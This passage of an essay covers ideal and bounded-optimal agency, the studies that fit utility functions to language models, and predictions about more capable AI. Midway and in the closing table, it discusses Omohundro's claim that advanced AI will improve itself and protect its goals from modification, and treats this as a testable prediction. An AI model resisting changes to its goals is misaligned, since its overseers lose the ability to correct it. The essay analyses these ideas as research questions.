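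RobertM also considers the results on model size mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, but the second trend was noisy. In Google's Gemma 3 family, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions. Hägele and colleagues got a clearer result from networks they trained to imitate a step-by-step search for the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. RobertM replies that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, which is different from pursuing the wrong goal.

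One member of the team agreed that the name had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Another member, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, still expects such measured trends to predict the errors of stronger systems better than thought experiments do. For present models, the measure is more useful for judging what repeated attempts could fix than for judging whether a model has a goal.

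### Consistent choices

An agent can be bounded optimal without having preferences of its own. But to predict what an agent will do by assuming that it maximises something, we need to know what that is. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They put each pair in both orders and fitted a formula to the answers:

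P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is the variance of that utility between answers, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. Preferences are cyclic if x is preferred to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would make a quarter of all triples cyclic, but in the largest models fewer than 1% were. These models also valued a gamble at close to the average utility of its possible results. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they chose their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

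An absence of preference cycles is weak evidence that a model maximises anything that affects its behaviour, because a program that always chose the outcome with the shorter description would have no cycles either. The result for gambles is harder to explain away, but it still concerns answers to questions about hypothetical outcomes.

The answers also depend on how one asks. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A reader who reran the experiment got a rate of 6.2 to 1, which fell to 1.7 to 1 when each option also stated who would die. Mazeika replied that the models have no single utility function, and that the rates come much closer to 1 to 1 when a model reasons before answering. A utility function fitted to a model's answers at one level of reasoning may therefore not describe its answers at another.

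In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when a model is allowed to answer that it is indifferent. They also gave opinion surveys to five leading models. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's responses by more than the typical difference between countries' responses.

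Preferences about money show a similar inconsistency. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a customer to six models and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. Suppose a model estimates that the customer would pay up to $400 for flight A and $300 for flight B, and that the tickets cost $250 and $200. Flight A then leaves the customer $150 better off and flight B $100, so B would have to be $50 cheaper to be equally attractive. When asked directly for that price difference, the models gave answers so persistently inconsistent with their separate valuations that no single utility function could fit both. However, this tests the models' estimates of somebody else's preferences.

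Some of the inconsistency may be error rather than a lack of preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for estimating preferences and error together from fifteen kinds of choice. A model's choices may also be a better guide to its preferences than its own reports. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) gave models choices with uncertain results and found that preferences inferred from those choices described later actions much better than stated preferences did.

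*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. For each of seven models, the researchers fitted a ranking of outcomes to some of the model's choices, and the rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. Each model then wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if the entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the prompts, and preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about what chance would produce.

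The models could do better work when told to. Entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons, and incident reports became 66 words longer on average. The rewards were only promised in a prompt, and a model might have had no reason to believe they were real. But the models didn't ignore claims about what winning would lead to altogether. When the prompt said that winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries whose prompts mentioned no sponsor.

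## What the standards predict about more capable AI

The preferences researchers infer from current models' answers poorly predict how hard the models will work. Some theorists still expect that as agents become more capable, it will become easier to predict what they will achieve. If we know an agent's goal and it rarely makes a mistake we could spot, we can forecast the outcome without knowing how the agent will reach it.

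### Predicting results without predicting moves

In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of visiting a city he doesn't know and having a friend drive him to the airport. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can confidently predict that they will reach the airport, and he would predict the same if the friend lived in another part of the city. He only has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough and knows the roads.

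Chess works the same way. A weak player trying to guess Garry Kasparov's next move can only pick the move that looks best to him, and he would pick the same move for a lesser grandmaster. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only his forecast of who will win. *Vinge's Principle*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, adds that as we become more confident in a chess program's strength, we become surer of the result and less sure of its next move. Anyone who could predict every move of a superhuman program could play as well as it does.

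An opponent can be unpredictable without being capable, as Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains with an imaginary chess program. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each move that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue might make, and a program called RandomBlue picks moves at random with exactly those probabilities. At every turn the observer expects the same moves from both programs, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. He thinks an unlikely move by Deep Blue probably means that it found something he missed, while an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably just bad. He can expect the same moves but different results only because he can't calculate everything that follows from his beliefs about single moves.

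Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines efficiency, the property behind these forecasts, relative to an observer and within a particular domain. An agent is epistemically efficient if the observer can't predict the direction of its errors, and instrumentally efficient if its strategy achieves its goal at least as well as the best strategy the observer can think of. A superintelligent AI might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but we shouldn't expect to know that its estimate is 10% too high, because it could correct that error itself.

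The prices of heavily traded shares come close to this standard over short periods, because anyone who foresees a large change can profit from it, but companies' strategies don't. For example, a company's share price often rises when it dismisses its chief executive, even if investors had known for years that he was a bad choice. The mistake persisted because they couldn't make money by correcting it. A large organisation can therefore have plenty of intelligence and resources without being efficient.

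Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares chess programs from 1985 and 2015. An amateur could notice that the older program moved its queen too often. An unaided amateur couldn't find any such harmful habit in the newer one, so his best explanation for any of its moves was that the move helped it win. A grandmaster with hours to study a position might still have found a mistake in the newer program's play.

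A commenter on Arbital's definitions objected that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on efficiency. AI systems that are smarter than people in only some ways could already be very valuable and raise much the same safety problems. If so, many of the AI systems we most need to forecast will still make mistakes we can predict.

### Predictions without a known goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that we can predict some behaviour without knowing an agent's goal. He expected sufficiently advanced AI of any design to have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless explicitly counteracted. Goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves. Self-improving systems will then tend to express their goals as utility functions and act more like the rational agents of economics. Almost all will protect their utility functions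 from modification, although Omohundro described exceptions that would want to change theirs.

Some standards of ideal agency don't support these predictions. AIXI has nothing to gain from better code, and nothing in the worlds it considers could alter its utility function. A bounded optimal agent already runs the best program for its machine. An agent can gain from better code only if computation uses up its resources and it has not yet found the best program, and it has a goal to protect only if something could rewrite the agent. Real AI systems meet both conditions. Omohundro's drives therefore follow more from how real agents differ from AIXI than from how they resemble it.

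The resources needed to act on these drives also limit them. An agent with ten letters left to sort would gain little by spending a week rewriting its code.

### AIXI as an upper reference point

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin, Hutter, Legg, Orseau, Wyeth and others, 2026) places AI systems on a continuum. It studies the range from artificial general intelligence, at about the human level, to superintelligence, which it describes informally as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, is at the far end of the continuum. The paper considers this endpoint well understood and uses it to give the discussion of superintelligence some formal grounding.

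AIXI sets an upper limit on expected reward, and Genewein and colleagues warn that even a superintelligent AI would not be omnipotent. But the limit is far above anything a physical machine could reach. Arbital's time machine, an imaginary device that always outputs the action with the best result, could produce a 4,096-bit encryption key at once. Arbital recommends it as a picture of unbiased choice, not as a guide to what a superintelligent AI could do, and the same caution applies to AIXI.

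The endpoint also doesn't determine how fast AI will approach it. Genewein and colleagues estimate the speed from trends over the past decade. Each year, a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much computing, investment in hardware has multiplied by about 2.5, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Together these give a yearly growth factor of 11.25 in "effective compute", which they round down to ten.

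Tenfold yearly growth in computation could lead to slow or fast progress. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computation as the last, AI will advance by one step a year. If ability grows in proportion to computation, it will also grow tenfold a year. We can't tell from AIXI's equation which is right, because it has no term for the amount of computation.

### Do real agents approximate an ideal?

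The blogger nostalgebraist commented on *Embedded World-Models* that embeddedness would make theories like AIXI irrelevant, and also published the comment as *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* The argument starts with a set S of strategies that agents can carry out. A theorist then defines an ideal rule R, which compares all the strategies in S and follows the best. R can compete with every strategy in S, but it usually needs too much computation to belong to S. For example, Solomonoff's theory of prediction combines computable strategies using an uncomputable rule.

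Any agent that somebody builds is a single member of S. Some programs in S already average the predictions of several models, so even if averaging is a good idea, we can learn from the ideal only about the extra advantage of doing it on a scale that no program can manage. A strong chess player may often choose the same moves as the rule "consult all possible chess players, then weight their moves by past performance", but nostalgebraist denies that she follows it even approximately, because she consults nobody.

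Another participant replied that minimax had been useful to chess programmers even though no computer can carry it out in full. Minimax starts from the final positions, where the result is known, and works backward, assuming that each side always picks its best move. If there are about 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves, one by each side, then a game of 40 pairs can be played in about 10^120 ways.

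In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) proposed looking only a few moves ahead and using a formula to estimate the value of the positions reached. The formula gives a pawn 1 point, a queen 9 and the king 200, so losing the king outweighs everything else. His type A program examines every line to the same depth. Its estimates can be misleading if the search stops halfway through an exchange of pieces, so his type B program follows forcing lines further. It also skips unpromising moves. Shannon's work supports the reply because he started with an ideal that no machine could carry out and arrived at a practical design.

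The counterargument is that a shortened version of an ideal isn't necessarily a good method. For example, the infinite series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − … for π gives 3.04 after ten terms, while John Machin's formula gives 3.1416 after six. Both approach π, but this doesn't explain why Machin's is more accurate when we stop early. Similarly, a chess program that gave queens no value would play perfectly if it could search to the end of the game. Shannon's program took its structure from minimax, but he based his estimates of the pieces' values on knowledge of chess.

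Strong play may not need that structure. *From Grind to Grasp* cites a neural network that learned from the values a chess engine's search had assigned to moves, and then played strongly without searching. Researchers disagree about whether chess networks look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found signs that the network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, looks ahead to future moves when choosing the current one, while *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* argues the opposite. We can predict that the network will beat an amateur without settling this disagreement.

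Sometimes the ideal is also the wrong guide to results. The chess programmer cosmobobak distinguishes at least two meanings of "optimal chess". A minimax-optimal player never turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss, and chooses arbitrarily among the remaining moves. The other kind does as well as possible against its actual opponent. If a player starts without a queen, the position is almost certainly lost against perfect play, so every legal move is minimax-optimal. Yet a version of the chess program Leela trained for this handicap wins most of its games against people. It beats even strong players who easily defeat Stockfish, another leading program, when Stockfish has the same handicap. Stockfish is better at ordinary chess, but it plays roughly as if its opponent won't make mistakes.

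Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, also an AI researcher, disagreed about how much such details matter in general. Yudkowsky held that knowing the real world is messy helps a forecaster little unless the mess shifts the outcome in a predictable direction. Ngo replied that it does, because the abstract picture of an agent that chooses actions for their results applies less well in a messy world. In handicap chess, the details clearly shift the forecast, and a programmer who knew how people go wrong could predict which program would do better.

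The objection about chess players is convincing against anyone who infers an agent's internal workings from an ideal. It is weaker against the argument from efficiency, which is only about results. Some theories that compare strategies from outside are also still useful. The mail sorter had few enough strategies for such a comparison to identify a program an engineer could build.

### Mistakes that cost too much to avoid

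Another commenter on Arbital's definitions offered a short proof that superintelligent AI is efficient at every task. If people could predict one of its errors, the AI could too, because by definition it predicts its own errors better than people do. It wouldn't knowingly keep a bias, so it would have no errors that people could predict.

The last step fails if correcting the error costs more than it is worth. Suppose an agent orders repairs for machines that break down because of a faulty pump 80% of the time and a faulty valve 20% of the time. The right repair earns $10 and the wrong one earns nothing. Analysing a machine's records always identifies the fault but costs $3 in computing. An agent that always replaces the pump earns $8 on average, while one that always analyses the records earns $7. If another agent with the same goal pays only 50 cents for the analysis, it should analyse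 the records every time, which earns it $9.50.

The first agent is running the better of the two programs for its costs, and it may know that a fifth of its repairs are wrong. An inspector who has read the records can predict every mistake it makes, and might wrongly conclude that it has an irrational preference for replacing pumps.

The argument from efficiency therefore applies only to errors that cost less to avoid than they lose. Reducing an estimate by 10% takes almost no computing, so any capable agent should correct its estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms if people can see the error. But an error that loses $2 on average and costs $3 to avoid can persist no matter how intelligent the agent is.

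In more than 12 million online chess games, human players spent more time on positions where further thought was more useful, and this relationship was closer among stronger players. Greater skill thus seems to include knowing when further thought is worth the time, as bounded optimality would predict.

### When computing gets cheaper

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $3 analysis would cost less than $2 after about two months. The best program would then start analysing the records, and a forecast based on the agent's old habit would fail. A trained model may keep the habit longer, because it won't change until somebody retrains it or it learns on the job.

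Genewein and colleagues assume, more cautiously, that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Prices have fallen faster than this, partly because suppliers compete and serve their models more efficiently.

For bounded optimality, it matters why AI becomes cheaper to run. With cheaper hardware, the same budget buys a faster machine, and the best program for that machine may be different. With better software, the agent runs a better program on the machine it already has. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that software improvements cut the computation needed to run openly available models to about a third each year. If so, a typical program from last year used at least three times as much computation as its task required.

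A standard that measures performance against cost also needs a date, because the cost of reaching a given score falls over time. Suppose one agent reaches a certain score for $1, and a year later another reaches it for 20 cents. If costs fall 13-fold a year, the second agent is behind the trend, which would have brought the cost down to about 8 cents. But that rate is uncertain. It is an average over tests of reasoning, mathematics and science, and Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of fivefold to tenfold a year. At a fivefold rate, the second agent is exactly on the trend.

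The cost of driving a metre or running a laboratory experiment isn't falling nearly this fast, so an agent that acts in the physical world should do more computing per action over time. Its total spending on computing may not fall. Genewein and colleagues mention cyber-defence, where cheaper AI encourages both attackers and defenders to use much more of it. In such a contest, as in matching pennies, the ratio between the two sides' computing may matter more than the price of computing.

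### Results worth keeping

So far, each decision has used its own computation, but an agent can also save results for later. *From Grind to Grasp* defines a system's grasp as the performance it can reach with each amount of work, given a fixed allowance of outside information. A system with poor grasp may still succeed by doing a great deal of work, which the paper calls "grind". One system's grasp dominates another's if it can reach every performance level the other can, using no more work than the other needs. Often neither dominates, because one system performs better with a little work and the other with a lot. A fall in the price of work can then change which system a customer should choose.

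Chess programs save work with endgame tables, which list the results of positions with few pieces left. Building such a table is a different job from playing chess and takes far more work than looking up a result. The Game of Life has a similar shortcut, an algorithm called Hashlife, which stores blocks of cells together with what they turn into so that it doesn't have to recompute repeated patterns.

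An agent has to judge whether it will use a result often enough to justify producing it. Suppose a table costs $1,000 to build and saves $20 of computing each time the agent uses it, so it pays for itself after 50 uses. An observer who watched only the first few tasks would think the agent was wasting money. But if all the uses come next year, when computing costs a thirteenth as much, each one saves only about $1.54 and a table built now needs 650 uses to pay for itself. The agent would do better to wait and build the table then for about $77. When prices fall this quickly, an agent therefore gains more from producing results it will use soon. Keeping a result also takes work, because somebody or something has to store it, protect it and find it again.

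In September 2026, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens to prove that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. The next day, a paper reused the computer-checkable form of the proof to establish a further result. Whether the proof also improves mathematicians' understanding depends on whether it contains methods that reduce their work on related problems.

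### What would count against the predictions

The first two predictions hold for any agent that comes close to meeting any of the standards, as long as we know its goal and correcting mistakes takes few enough resources. Standards that require good results only in the long run don't specify when those results will appear. The next two predictions hold only if computation uses significant resources or the agent can be changed. The last requires measurements of a particular machine, its training and its tasks.

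| Prediction about a more capable agent | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| It makes few mistakes that others can predict and that it could cheaply avoid | People with no extra information keep predicting the direction of its errors, and a cheap correction would remove them |
| Its surprising moves tend to lead to better results than observers expected | Its surprising moves usually lead to worse results than observers expected |
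| It computes more when computing becomes cheaper or more valuable | The price falls and more computing would clearly help, but it computes no more even after retraining |
| It improves its code and protects its goal unless its designers prevent this | It repeatedly passes up cheap and safe chances to do so, although nobody trained it to |
| It uses a particular shortcut or stores a particular result | Another method is clearly better at the measured costs, and the agent has had ample practice but does not adopt it |

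A single failure could mean that the agent is less capable than we thought, or that we were wrong about its goal. A forecaster can protect almost any prediction by changing the goal afterward, for example by claiming that a chess program that lost its queen was trying to lose it. To make the test fair, the forecaster has to fix the goal in advance. This is easy in chess, but much harder for a language model whose fitted preferences don't predict its effort.

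For a narrow task, researchers could use the difference between Deep Blue and RandomBlue as a test. Before each change a coding agent makes, experienced programmers would estimate how likely it is to make various changes and how likely the finished program is to pass a hidden set of tests. If the agent is better than the programmers at this task, its most surprising changes should lead to finished programs that pass more often than the programmers estimated. If those programs pass less often, the surprising changes are probably mistakes.
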